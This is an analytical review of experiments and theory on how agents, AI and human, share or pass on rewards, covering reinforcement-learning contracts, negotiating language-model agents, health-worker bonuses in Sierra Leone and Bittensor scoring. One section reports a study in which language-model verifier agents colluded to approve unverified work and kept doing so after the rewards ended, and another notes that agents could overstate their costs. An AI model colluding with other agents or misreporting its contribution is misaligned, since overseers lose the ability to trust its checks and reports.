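In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let agents give away 10 points of their own reward while playing Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting together is best for both players but foraging is safer. Two players who hunt together get 2 points each, and a player who forages always gets 1. A player who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version.

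The researchers proved that agents who play a single round give nothing in equilibrium. Whatever the other player does, an agent is 10 points better off if it keeps the gift. Yet the option to give still affected which equilibrium the programs reached while learning. The table shows how often they ended up hunting together, out of 1,024 runs for each version:

| Loss from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
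|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to early gifts, which they say soften the loss from hunting alone. That explanation is doubtful for a single round, because the gift cannot depend on what the recipient does, so it raises the reward from hunting and foraging equally. The improvement probably comes from how the programs learn rather than from any bargain between them.

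The proof matters more than the table for delegated payment. If a middle agent can decide what to pay after the work is done and never needs the subagent again, it has no reason to pay anything, so the subagent needs a binding promise of payment.

### How much reward must change hands

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied games in which every player commits beforehand to give a fixed share of its future reward to the others. They calculated the smallest share that makes cooperation each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

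In their prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 1 for itself by defecting, or gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets nothing. Now let each player keep a share $s$ of its reward and hand over the rest. Cooperating costs a player 1, of which it feels only $s$. It also raises the other player's reward by 3, of which $3(1-s)$ comes back. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

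$$3(1-s)>s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s<\tfrac34.$$

Each player must hand over more than a quarter of its reward. The table shows what one player ends up with at different shares:

| Share each hands over | Cooperate, if other cooperates | Defect, if other cooperates | Cooperate, if other defects | Defect, if other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
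| 30% | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

In a chain of delegated payment, money usually flows only one way. If only one of these players pays, it must give up more than a third of its reward to get the other to cooperate. The payer itself still defects, because it receives none of the other player's reward. It ends up with about 2.67 and the other player with 1.33, compared with 1 each if nobody pays. Both gain, but their total is 4 instead of the 6 they would get from a mutual agreement.

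Larger groups need larger transfers if everyone shares equally. With three players, where the benefit of 3 is split between the other two, each must hand over more than 40 per cent. With ten players, the figure rises to 75 per cent. But sharing with everyone is wasteful when a player depends on only one other. Willis and colleagues also consider three players in a ring, each of whom can help only the next one along. If each pays only the player who helps it, a quarter is enough again, as it would be in a ring of any size. A chain in which each agent relies on the one directly below it has the same advantage.

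These calculations assume that somebody can enforce the agreement and that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. They also do not show whether self-interested agents would find the agreement by themselves.

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two learning agents that could swap shares in each other's reward. The agents played the same version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, in which they lose a total of 2 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

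| Rule | Joint reward after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Researchers split all reward equally | −2 |
| Agents choose in each round whether to share, and both must agree | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

Simply giving agents the option to share their reward failed because an agent always did best by refusing to share and defecting. Trading worked, probably because a completed trade stays in force until both agents agree to reverse it, so neither can cancel it just before defecting. When the agents traded in blocks of 10 per cent, each ended up with about 60 per cent of the other's reward, although anything over a third would have been enough in this game by Willis and colleagues' method. The agents also learned slowly and at first drifted towards mutual defection.

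### Games played over time

Cooperation in a longer game is a matter of degree, and nobody can write down the reward for every possible strategy. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated the necessary transfer by experiment. They trained agents to be selfish, then raised, step by step, the share of its reward that each agent gave to the others. They looked for the smallest transfer at which the group performed close to its best.

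| Game | Agents | What selfish agents do | Share each must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | Pick the last apples, so none grow back | 67–71% |
| Clean Up | 7 | Leave the river dirty for too long | 71–75% |

The change in Commons Harvest was abrupt. The group collected 295 apples on average when agents handed over 67 per cent, and 540 when they handed over 71 per cent.

In a recorded run of Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and receiving only a share of what the others picked. If each agent gives away 75 per cent of what it picks, split equally among the other six, the cleaner receives 12.5 per cent of all the apples. That is nearly as much as the other agents, who would each end up with about 14.6 per cent if they picked equal amounts.

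These thresholds are probably overestimates because, by design, the agents had already learned to be selfish. Agents that had never met others learned to cooperate with slightly smaller transfers, although more slowly. The estimates also rest on only five training runs per game. In a third game, about collecting mushrooms, sharing reward did not help. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because the group did best when one agent behaved selfishly.

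### Contracts that the payer learns

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained a top payer to choose payments that depend on results, unlike a fixed share, which pays an agent whether or not it did anything useful. At each step of a task, the top payer looks at the situation and offers a contract that sets a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the contract and acts. The top payer then sees the outcome but not the action. Payments can't be negative, a condition called limited liability.

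In one of their examples, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the top payer. A payment of 1 for a good outcome is just enough to make the agent willing to work, because it then expects to gain 0.1 whether it works or shirks. The top payer expects to gain 0.5 if the agent works but only 0.06 if it shirks.

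During training, the agent learns its best response to the current contracts, then the top payer learns the best contracts to offer that agent, and the cycle repeats. For a task with $T$ steps, Ivanov and colleagues prove that this reaches an equilibrium after at most $T+1$ rounds. The contracts settle in reverse order, starting with the last step.

This equilibrium excludes threats that the top payer would not want to carry out. Suppose the task in the example has two such steps. The top payer could threaten to pay nothing at the second step if the first one fails. If the agent believed this, the top payer could offer less for success at the first step and raise its total gain from 1 to about 1.06. But once the first step has failed, carrying out the threat would reduce the top payer's gain by 0.34, so a well-informed agent would not believe it.

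The proof assumes that both sides solve their learning problems exactly and that the agent breaks ties in the top payer's favour. In the example, a payment of 0.99 instead of 1 would eliminate most of the top payer's gain. Small extra payments, which Ivanov and colleagues call "nudging", guard against such errors. In tests on random decision trees, the top payer came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible result without nudging. But during training it had access to the agent's estimates of what each action was worth, which an independent subcontractor would have good reason to hide.

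They then tried the method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other coin, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. The top payer achieved this by paying just over 30 per cent of the total reward. New agents, trained from scratch under the learned contracts, followed the top payer's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of situations. A constant subsidy of the same total amount worked much less well.

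However, this top payer was a benevolent outsider that brought new money into the game. It weighted a point of the agents' reward ten times as heavily as a point of its own spending. A middle agent would have to pay the 30 per cent out of its own earnings.

### Language-model agents that negotiate their shares

Language-model agents can also negotiate pay in words. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they do this in two stages. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment. After the task, each agent adds up the group's total reward and estimates how much lower it would have been without its own work. It uses this estimate to argue for a share, and the others can accept, refuse or make a counter-offer.

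The first test was the lever-and-door game. An equal division of the gain gives each agent 4.5, so the one that leaves through the door should pay the other 5.5. Agents that could not negotiate failed, and those with ordinary negotiation succeeded only occasionally. Agents using only the first stage cooperated, but whichever agent secured a deal first often got too much. When they used both stages, they split the gain almost equally.

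In the second test, four heroes fight a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing others or drawing the monster's attacks, although the team needs all three. The team also receives up to 100 points for winning, and fewer if it takes longer or loses heroes. The heroes concentrated on attacking when they used ordinary negotiation, but shared the job of drawing attacks and performed better when they used both stages. Without the second stage, the hero that drew the most attacks received about 5 to 6 per cent too little in two versions of the game, and the main healer received about 4 per cent too little in another.

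The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on lines of code, design decisions, documents and bug fixes. The figures are percentages of the total:

| Role | BMI calculator: benchmark | BMI calculator: reward | Painting program: benchmark | Painting program: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5 | 15 | 4.3–10.0 | 5 |
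| Counsellor | 2.1–6.4 | 3 | 1.3–3.8 | 5 |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4 | 20 | 5.9–16.3 | 20 |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7 | 25 | 8.6–20.0 | 10 |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1 | 25 | 26.4–39.1 | 35 |
| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9 | 12 | 15.6–25.9 | 25 |

Only seven of the twelve rewards fall within the benchmark ranges, even though the ranges are wide and Hua and colleagues consider the match close. On the BMI calculator, the technology chief made two of the six design decisions and received the same reward as the programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code. It is also unclear how much the test shows about negotiation, because Hua and colleagues at one point describe the rewards as "human-assigned".

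The procedure's main weakness is that each agent assesses itself. Suppose the agent at the lever claims that pulling it costs 4 instead of 1. The apparent gain from escaping falls from 9 to 6, and an equal split gives each agent 3. The other agent then pays 7, the claimed cost plus that share. The agent at the lever really earns 6, which is 1.5 more than if it had reported the true cost, and the other earns 3. Within the procedure, only the other agent's scepticism can make such a claim unprofitable.

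The formula for the second stage doesn't determine how the agents split the gain either. It is meant to be a Shapley value, but it counts only the agent's contribution to the full group, and because the weights add up to 1, it equals the leave-one-out value. In the lever-and-door game, nobody escapes if either agent is missing, so each can claim the whole gain of 9. The final split therefore depends on bargaining skill as well as contribution.

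*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a central evaluator assess each agent's contribution. The evaluator would rerun the task with different agents replaced by a standard substitute, score the results and calculate the Shapley values. This would prevent agents from overstating their own contributions, but it would also take away their power to set payments. The proposal has no experimental support.

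### Paying for a hidden choice of model

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that buys help from a language model to do a job for a client. The agent secretly chooses the model and its token budget, which limits how much text the model may generate before it must answer. The client sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of their value.

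They first measured how accuracy rises with the number of tokens $x$. Their tests fit the curve

$$q(x)=M\left(1-e^{-k(x-b)}\right),$$

where $M$ is the model's highest possible accuracy, $k$ is how quickly it gets there, and $b$ is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. If each token costs $c$, the agent keeps buying tokens until the last one adds less than $c$ to its own payment. A larger share leads it to buy more tokens, and above some threshold it switches to a better and more expensive model.

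Their figures for two Llama models on mathematics problems show why this threshold matters. The larger model costs four times as much per token. The agent's share and the client's gain work out as follows:

| Agent's share | Model it chooses | Accuracy | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| Just under 37% | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| Just over 37% | Larger | 70% | 45 |

Raising the share from 14 per cent to just under 37 per cent makes the client worse off. A slightly larger share makes the better model worthwhile for the agent, and the client then gains more than it would with any smaller share.

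Sreenivas and Larson next tested whether a simple learning algorithm would find these thresholds without knowing the curves. It played 2,000 rounds of 16 questions for each of six pairs of models:

| Cheaper and dearer model | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma E2B and Gemma E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
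| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | Above 1 | Always the cheaper model |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | None | Always the dearer model |

The four learned thresholds were within about 12 per cent of the predictions, and the algorithm got the two one-sided cases right. Eight pairings on a broader set of exam questions gave similar results. A second algorithm, which learned what share to offer an already trained agent, also came close to the theoretical optimum.

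This is good evidence that the theory describes learners of this type, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers built the mathematical form of the agent's payoff into the algorithm to speed up learning. A more general algorithm showed similar trends. When a much stronger language model made the decisions instead, it mostly picked the right model but not the right token budget.

The experiment has one client and one agent, with no subagents. Adding a middle agent would make the better model harder to get and reduce the client's gain. Suppose the middle agent keeps half of the share it receives. To get 37 per cent to the agent that picks the Llama model, the client would have to give up about 73 per cent, leaving itself a gain of about 19. It would do better to give up 19 per cent, accept the smaller model and gain about 32.

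### Collusion, and the missing test of kickbacks

Agents that check each other's work may agree to be lenient. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens to such an arrangement once it is no longer rewarded. Pairs of language-model agents verified each other's work under a rule that required more evidence than they could send. The rewards favoured approval, and the pairs learned to break the rule and approve each other's work.

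The collusion generally continued after the reward stopped, even when the researcher told the agents there was no more reward. Replacing one agent broke up the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent often kept approving unverified work, and while rewards continued, it could also start colluding with the new agent. Collusion ended when the researcher erased both agents' memories or removed the limit on how much evidence they could send. With the limit removed, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work.

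Tirole's condition for preventing bribes assumes that a supervisor weighs the reward for honesty against the bribe each time. But an agent that has learned from its own history that it can ignore a rule may not change its behaviour when the payments change. The behaviour in Cahyono's experiment only loosely resembles a kickback, though, because the agents did not pay each other and the rule they broke was impossible to follow.

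None of these experiments tests kickbacks between a paying agent and its subagents. The agents that trade shares or negotiate do so openly, and the agent that hides its choice of model has no subagents to collude with. The clones in the Vickrey society have no way to pay each other back.

A direct test would need a middle agent that chooses between subagents, a top payer that reimburses part of the bill, and a private channel through which a subagent could return money to the middle agent. Researchers could then vary how much of the returned money is lost in transfer and how much the top payer pays for evidence of padded bills. If the theory describes language-model agents, kickbacks should stop once that payment satisfies Tirole's condition.

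## Experiments with people who may share or divide rewards

People face the same choice as a middle agent when they are the first to receive a reward that others helped to earn. The winning team in the balloon contest fixed every recruiter's share, but a field experiment in Sierra Leone let the people who received the reward decide how much to share. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*. They ran it with the national community health programme, whose part-time workers visit pregnant women, new mothers and young children at home.

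### A bonus for health visits

The experiment covered 372 health units, each with one supervisor and about eight workers. Supervisors train the workers but do not hire, fire or promote anyone. They also join some visits, which helps villagers trust a worker they mostly know as a farmer or shopkeeper.

The researchers randomly divided the units into four equal groups. From May 2018 to August 2019, three of the groups received a bonus of 2,000 leones (about $0.25) for each visit that a worker reported by text message, and the fourth received no bonus. The bonus went to the worker in one group, to the supervisor in another, and half to each in the third. Everyone kept their fixed monthly allowance, worth about $18 for a worker and $29 for a supervisor. To include unreported visits, the researchers also asked a sample of households how many visits they had received in about six months.

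| Who receives the bonus | Visits per household | Share of visits reported | Monthly bonus cost per worker, in leones | Extra visits per 2,000 leones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | 23% | 0 | – |
| Worker | 7.4 | 90% | 52,000 | 2.2 |
| Supervisor | 7.4 | 41% | 22,000 | 3.2 |
| Half to each | 8.7 | 51% | 38,000 | 5.4 |

The shared bonus added about 3.4 visits per household, and each of the one-sided bonuses added about 2.1. Deserranno and colleagues emphasise that the increase was 61 per cent larger under the shared bonus, but total visits were only 17 per cent higher than under the one-sided bonuses. If sharing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between the shared bonus and either one-sided bonus about 4 or 5 times in 100.

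Other measures support the result. Visits did not get shorter, and about 15 per cent of young children had recently had a fever under the shared bonus, compared with 21 per cent without any bonus. When the researchers asked social scientists to predict the best scheme, 52 per cent chose the worker's bonus and only 26 per cent chose the shared one.

### What the supervisors passed on

The group in which supervisors received the whole bonus is a direct test of delegated payment. The researchers told these supervisors that they could pass on as much of it as they liked, and that this might encourage the workers. A supervisor could have recreated the shared scheme by passing on half. According to an argument that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, it shouldn't matter who receives the money first if such deals cost nothing to make.

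Only 19 per cent of these supervisors shared any of their bonus with their workers. The average supervisor received about 22,700 leones a month for each worker and gave that worker about 700. Workers gave back about 100, so the net transfer was under 3 per cent of the bonus (Deserranno and colleagues put it more cautiously at less than 10 per cent). A supervisor with eight workers collected about 180,000 leones a month in bonuses, on top of an allowance of 250,000.

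Visits still rose in this group, apparently because supervisors worked harder themselves. The share of households visited with the supervisor present rose from 16 to 22 per cent. A middle agent that keeps the money can therefore still improve the result if its own help is valuable.

When the researchers asked supervisors why they had passed on so little, 75 per cent said paying workers for more visits was inappropriate, and 55 per cent said workers would not trust them to pay. None said they deserved the money more than the workers did. But the survey took place in 2024, more than four years after the bonus ended, and few people would admit to greed.

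The supervisors' choices are better evidence. At the end of the experiment, they chose how to divide a future bonus, knowing that their choice had a 1-in-100 chance of taking effect for six months. Nearly two-thirds chose an equal split. They would have had no reason to give up control of the money if they could easily have paid workers themselves. Transfers were also small when the worker had more education or a better-paid second job than the supervisor. Deserranno and colleagues expect such workers to need more encouragement, so they take this as further evidence that something was blocking the payments.

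Self-interest may explain more of why supervisors kept the bonus than the paper suggests. Supervisors earned about 22,000 leones per worker when they received the whole bonus and 19,000 when they received half, a difference that could be due to chance. Passing on half would therefore not have made them richer, and would have left them better off only if they also valued the extra visits for their own sake. A supervisor who cared only about money could have kept the bonus for the same reason that middle agents in the theory offer too little.

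The design of the experiment also made side deals harder. Supervisors learned how many visits their whole unit had reported, but not how many each worker had reported, so a supervisor who promised a worker a payment per report could not check how much was owed. Only 11 per cent of the workers in this group knew that their supervisor received a bonus, so few could ask for a share, whereas subcontractors usually know at least that the prime contractor is being paid.

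### The cost of passing money on

Deserranno and colleagues built a model to estimate how much these obstacles mattered. If $e_1$ is the worker's effort and $e_2$ is the supervisor's, the number of visits is

$$y=\alpha e_1+\gamma e_1e_2.$$

The supervisor's effort is useless by itself but makes the worker's more productive. At the level of help supervisors gave under the shared bonus, each unit of the worker's effort produced about two and a half times as many visits as without help. This fits two other findings. Supervisors joined as many visits under the shared bonus as when they received the full 2,000 leones, presumably because their help achieved more with a motivated worker. Sharing also had nearly twice the effect of a one-sided bonus among workers with less than four years' experience, but only a slight advantage among more experienced workers, who need less help.

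The cost of side payments enters the model as a number $z$, which is what it costs a supervisor to give a worker 1 leone. It includes the supervisor's discomfort at paying and any extra needed to make up for the worker's distrust. Their estimate is 3.61, so these obstacles more than triple the cost. They inferred it from how quickly side payments shrink as the worker's official share grows. In the model, each extra leone of official pay replaces

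$$\frac{z+1}{2z}$$

leones of side payment. An estimate of 3.61 corresponds to a value of about 0.64 for this fraction. A value of 0.6 would imply that $z$ is 5, and a value of 0.7 would imply 2.5. The evidence that passing money on was costly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

In the model, the best scheme would give the worker 56 per cent of the bonus, close to the equal split in the experiment. That share depends heavily on how much supervisors contribute. If the worker's and supervisor's efforts reinforced each other 10 per cent less, the worker's best share would rise to about 80 per cent. The result is therefore a poor guide to paying a middle agent that only hands out tasks or checks them.

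Deserranno and colleagues also considered three other explanations for the success of the shared bonus:

- People left out of a one-sided bonus might have resented it and worked less. But supervisors worked no less when only workers received the bonus, and those left out were no less satisfied with their jobs.
- A shared bonus might have created gratitude or team spirit. Surveys found no sign of either in how people felt about the job or the organisation.
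- A second 1,000 leones might have motivated people much less than the first. If so, the bonuses should have had less effect on richer people, but the effect was about the same at every level of wealth.

The experiment provides little evidence about collusion, because the researchers deliberately limited the opportunity for it. A worker and a supervisor could have invented visits and split the bonus, but the researchers contacted the household for a random quarter of all reports, and a worker caught inventing a visit would have lost all future bonuses. Even in the group with the most false reports, only 3.6 per cent of workers ever reported a visit that the household did not confirm.

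Supervisors also had little to offer workers in return for money, since workers sent their reports directly to the researchers. Workers who received the whole bonus gave their supervisors only 0.3 per cent of it, or about 150 leones a month. A supervisor who decided which workers got paid might have received much more.

### Managers who favour their friends

In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) studied pickers on a British fruit farm who earned a set amount per kilogram. Each manager looked after about 20 pickers and decided who got which row of fruit and whose full crates to replace first. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a new crate loses about 8 per cent of the hour's output. Managers could therefore raise or lower a picker's earnings without spending their own money.

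Managers and pickers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm. A manager and a picker counted as connected if they had the same nationality, lived within five caravans of each other or had arrived at about the same time. The farm assigned people to fields according to how much fruit was ready, so the same picker worked under connected managers on some days and unconnected ones on others.

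In the first half of the 2003 season, managers earned a fixed wage. On 27 June, the researchers added a bonus that depended on the average productivity of all the pickers in a field. The bonus raised managers' hourly earnings by 7 per cent on average.

The 2006 draft of the paper reports results for 393 pickers and ten managers. When managers earned fixed wages, a picker gathered 9.5 per cent more fruit per hour when connected to every manager in the field than when connected to none. After managers began receiving a bonus, connections made no measurable difference. According to the 2009 version, managers with a bonus concentrated on the most able pickers, whether or not they were friends.

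A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why a bonus can have this effect. Suppose a manager has time to help only one picker. Her help would raise a friend's output by 1 kilogram, or an abler stranger's by 2. She earns $\beta$ for each extra kilogram anyone picks, and values each extra kilogram picked by her friend at $\sigma$. She helps the friend if

$$\beta+\sigma>2\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma>\beta.$$

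Without a bonus, $\beta$ is zero and even a slight friendship is enough. With a large enough bonus, she helps the stranger.

According to the draft, $\sigma$ could represent either affection or kickbacks from the picker. The data cannot separate the two, but the same remedy works for both, because the manager gives up the favour once it costs her more than it is worth. This resembles Tirole's condition for preventing bribes, except that his reward is for evidence rather than output.

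The favouritism hurt the farm as well as the other pickers. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that more connections between managers and workers reduced average productivity under fixed wages but had no effect under bonuses. Its summary of a companion study, *Incentives for Managers and Inequality among Workers*, reports that the bonus also widened the gap between the most and least productive workers and made the farm less likely to select the least able.

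Every manager started receiving the bonus on the same day, so something else that changed in midsummer could have contributed. The researchers looked for gradual changes within each half of the season and found none, which makes the bonus the most likely cause. Still, the study covers only one farm, and its ten managers may not be typical.

### Leaders who divide the team's output

Managers on the farm lost no earnings by granting favours until the bonus began. In the laboratory experiment in *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams* (van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton, 2008), leaders lost a point for every point they gave away. Eighty students at Tilburg University played in 20 teams of four for 15 rounds. In each round, every member chose to work or to shirk, and shirking earned a member 120 points. If $n$ members worked, the team produced $60n^2$ points, so one worker produced 60 and four produced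 960.

In half the teams, everyone received an equal share of the output. If all four members worked, each earned 240. But a member who shirked while the other three worked would earn 255, with 135 from the team and 120 from shirking, so shirking was always the selfish choice. In the other teams, a randomly chosen leader saw who had worked and then divided the output however she liked. A selfish leader would take everything, and members who expected this would not work.

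| Average per round | Equal shares | Leader divides |
|---|---|---|
| Members who worked | 1.75 | 3.03 |
| Team output | 314 | 682 |
| Team earnings, including points from shirking | 584 | 798 |
| Earnings of a member who was not the leader | 146 | 186 |
| Rounds in which all four worked | 19% | 63% |

Most leaders divided the output equally among those who had worked and gave shirkers nothing. When all four worked, leaders kept about 30 per cent on average, far less than the half or more predicted by the theory of a leader who overpays itself. They also paid workers more than they needed to, since slightly more than 120 points would have covered what each worker lost by not shirking.

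Much of this generosity was probably strategic. Eight of the ten leaders rewarded work for most of the game, but six of those eight later kept the entire output, one in round 11, one in round 13 and four in round 14. After that, their teams chose to work in only 3 of the remaining 40 decisions.

Van der Heijden and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which some leaders are fair and the rest are selfish. In a single round, a member who works receives 240 from a fair leader and nothing from a selfish one, so working is worthwhile only if at least half of all leaders are fair. With two rounds, a selfish leader may share in the first round to have more to take in the second. Working in the first round is then worthwhile even if only a quarter of leaders are fair. Each additional round halves the proportion needed, to about 1 in 33,000 with 15 rounds. The model correctly predicts that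 cooperation lasts until near the end and that it usually collapses because the leader takes everything.

Two of the ten teams with leaders earned barely more than they would have if nobody had worked. In both, the leader had divided the first round's output unevenly among the workers. The experiment made fair division unusually easy, because members were equally productive and the leader could see who had worked.

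*Team Incentives and Leadership* (Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) compared equal shares with division by a leader, and found the same results in teams whose members were equally productive and in teams whose members were not. *Limiting the Leader* (Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam, 2022) gave leaders less freedom. Its leaders can commit to paying members in proportion to what each invests, and can announce a claim on part of the revenue before the rest is divided. Such a commitment would prevent the grab in the final rounds, since the leader could take only what she had announced. But the game has several equilibria in which the leader monitors and everyone invests fully, so theory alone does not determine which one a team will reach.

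### Colleagues who assess each other

A top payer could avoid relying on a single leader by asking members to assess each other, but this creates a conflict of interest if they are competing for the same money. Suppose two people each produce 20 good items and report each other's output. Falsely reporting that the other made only 15 gains a person nothing if the top payer pays each of them per item, but it can win them the money if it goes to whoever has the higher count.

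*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) compared payment per item with a tournament in experiments where people did real work. Tournaments increased effort only when there were no "office politics", the paper's term for sabotage such as unfair assessments of colleagues. People who expect their rivals to mark them down have less reason to work hard.

Tournaments also made the work more careless. In a 2007 version of the study, the researchers adjusted output using an independent auditor's ratings, and the benefit of tournaments shrank further. A middle agent that divides a fixed budget according to subagents' assessments of each other would create a similar temptation to underrate rivals, since lowering one subagent's score leaves more money for the rest.

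### Why the students shared and the supervisors did not

The student leaders gave away most of what their teams produced, while the supervisors in Sierra Leone gave away almost nothing. The typical health worker had known their supervisor for about four years, whereas the students were strangers who met for about an hour, so the length of the relationship cannot explain the difference.

The students had more power over their leader than the health workers had over their supervisors. The students saw every division and could stop working in the next round, leaving the leader with little or nothing to divide. Most health workers did not know that their supervisor received a bonus. If they had known, a threat to work less would have been weak, because the health programme could penalise them for it. They could have stopped reporting visits, and the supervisor would have lost the bonus, but only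 about 10 per cent of supervisors said that a worker had ever threatened this.

The leaders also knew exactly whom to reward, unlike the supervisors. On the fruit farm, the employer already recorded every picker's output and could base the managers' bonus on it. Carpenter and colleagues' experiments show that it also matters who measures output.

Finally, the groups had different ideas of what was proper. The student leader's job was to divide the output, and an equal split among those who had worked was an obvious standard. Most of the supervisors thought it wrong to pay workers for visits, which may be partly why they kept the money. This norm might be weaker in a business where subcontracting is routine. None of these studies varied visibility, bargaining power and norms separately, so how much each contributed is unclear.

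## Schemes in use: AI networks, open-source funding and government subcontracting

Bittensor is a blockchain network where people sell AI services. Those who decide what others earn there lose nothing by it, whereas the student leaders in Tilburg and the supervisors in Sierra Leone lost a unit of their own money for every unit they passed on. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the network as a set of subnets, each a market for one service such as translation or file storage. A subnet's owner defines the task, miners do the work and validators score it. The network pays all three groups in newly created tokens.

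*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that since December 2025 the network has created half a TAO, its main token, every 12 seconds. At the prices of early 2026, that came to about $1.2 million a day across 128 subnets.

New tokens dilute the holdings of everyone who already owns some. A validator bears only a small part of that cost, so it is mostly rewarding miners with other people's money, like the middle agent with a separate budget for helpers. It therefore loses little by giving a friend a high score, unless the scoring rules penalise it for doing so.

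Within a subnet, miners as a group receive 41 per cent of the payout, validators and their backers 41 per cent, and the owner 18 per cent. Bittensor's *Emission* still gave this split in August 2026. Under a version that Bittensor's *Releases* dates to October 2026, the split starts unchanged, but each owner can reset it once a week. The owner may take up to 33 per cent, validators may get at most 50, and miners must get at least 33. An owner could therefore raise its share from 18 to 33 per cent by cutting miners to 33 and validators to 34. This makes the owner more like the middle agents in the theory, which set their own margins, although the rules cap the owner's margin.

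### How scores become payments

About every 72 minutes, by default, the network turns the validators' scores into payments. Each validator divides its score among the miners, and its opinion counts in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its backers have committed. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation. If $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake and $W_{ij}$ is its score for miner $j$, the benchmark for that miner is

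$$\overline W_j=\max\Bigl\{w:\sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w}S_i\ge\tfrac12\Bigr\}.$$

The benchmark is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, roughly a median weighted by stake. The network cuts any higher score down to the benchmark, a step called clipping. It then pays miners in proportion to their clipped scores, weighted by stake.

Validators earn through "bonds", which work like shares in the miners they score. A validator that supplies a quarter of a miner's stake-weighted score ends up with a quarter of that miner's bonds. If the miner earns 40 per cent of the miners' pay, those bonds bring the validator 10 per cent of the validators' pay. Bonds adjust gradually, so a sudden change in scores takes time to affect a validator's income. At the strictest setting, a validator gets no bonds for the part of a score that the network clips.

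Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake. Miner A deserves a score of 0.6 and miner B deserves 0.4. The third validator secretly favours B and gives it the whole score. Once the bonds have adjusted, the formulas give:

| What the third validator does | A's share of miners' pay | B's share of miners' pay | Third validator's share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores honestly | 60% | 40% | 25% |
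| Gives B everything, no clipping | 45% | 55% | 25% |
| Gives B everything, with clipping | 53% | 47% | 12% |
| Gives B everything, with clipping and 55% of the stake | 0% | 100% | 75% |

Without clipping, a validator's pay equals its share of the stake whatever scores it gives, so favouritism doesn't reduce its pay. With clipping, B gains 7 points, while the validator loses 13 from a pot of the same size. B's gain is too small to fund a kickback that covers the validator's loss, and a validator that owned B would also lose money.

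B still gains something, because clipping lowers scores that are too high but no rule raises scores that are too low, such as the zero the third validator gave A.

The protection disappears once the favouring validator has more than half the stake, because its own scores become the benchmark. In the last row, the two honest validators hold 45 per cent of the stake but earn only 25 per cent of the pay, so they would earn more by copying the dishonest validator's scores.

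### Stake, reward and performance

Many subnets were open to that kind of control. Lui and Sun collected daily records for about 121,600 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held a majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. One investor may control several of these wallets, though.

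They then calculated the correlations between stake, reward and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | About 0 |

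Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, the formula is designed to produce the strong link between stake and reward. The figures for miners are more troubling, because the formula for a miner's pay does not include its own stake. One harmless explanation is that successful miners leave their earnings staked, in which case reward leads to stake rather than the reverse.

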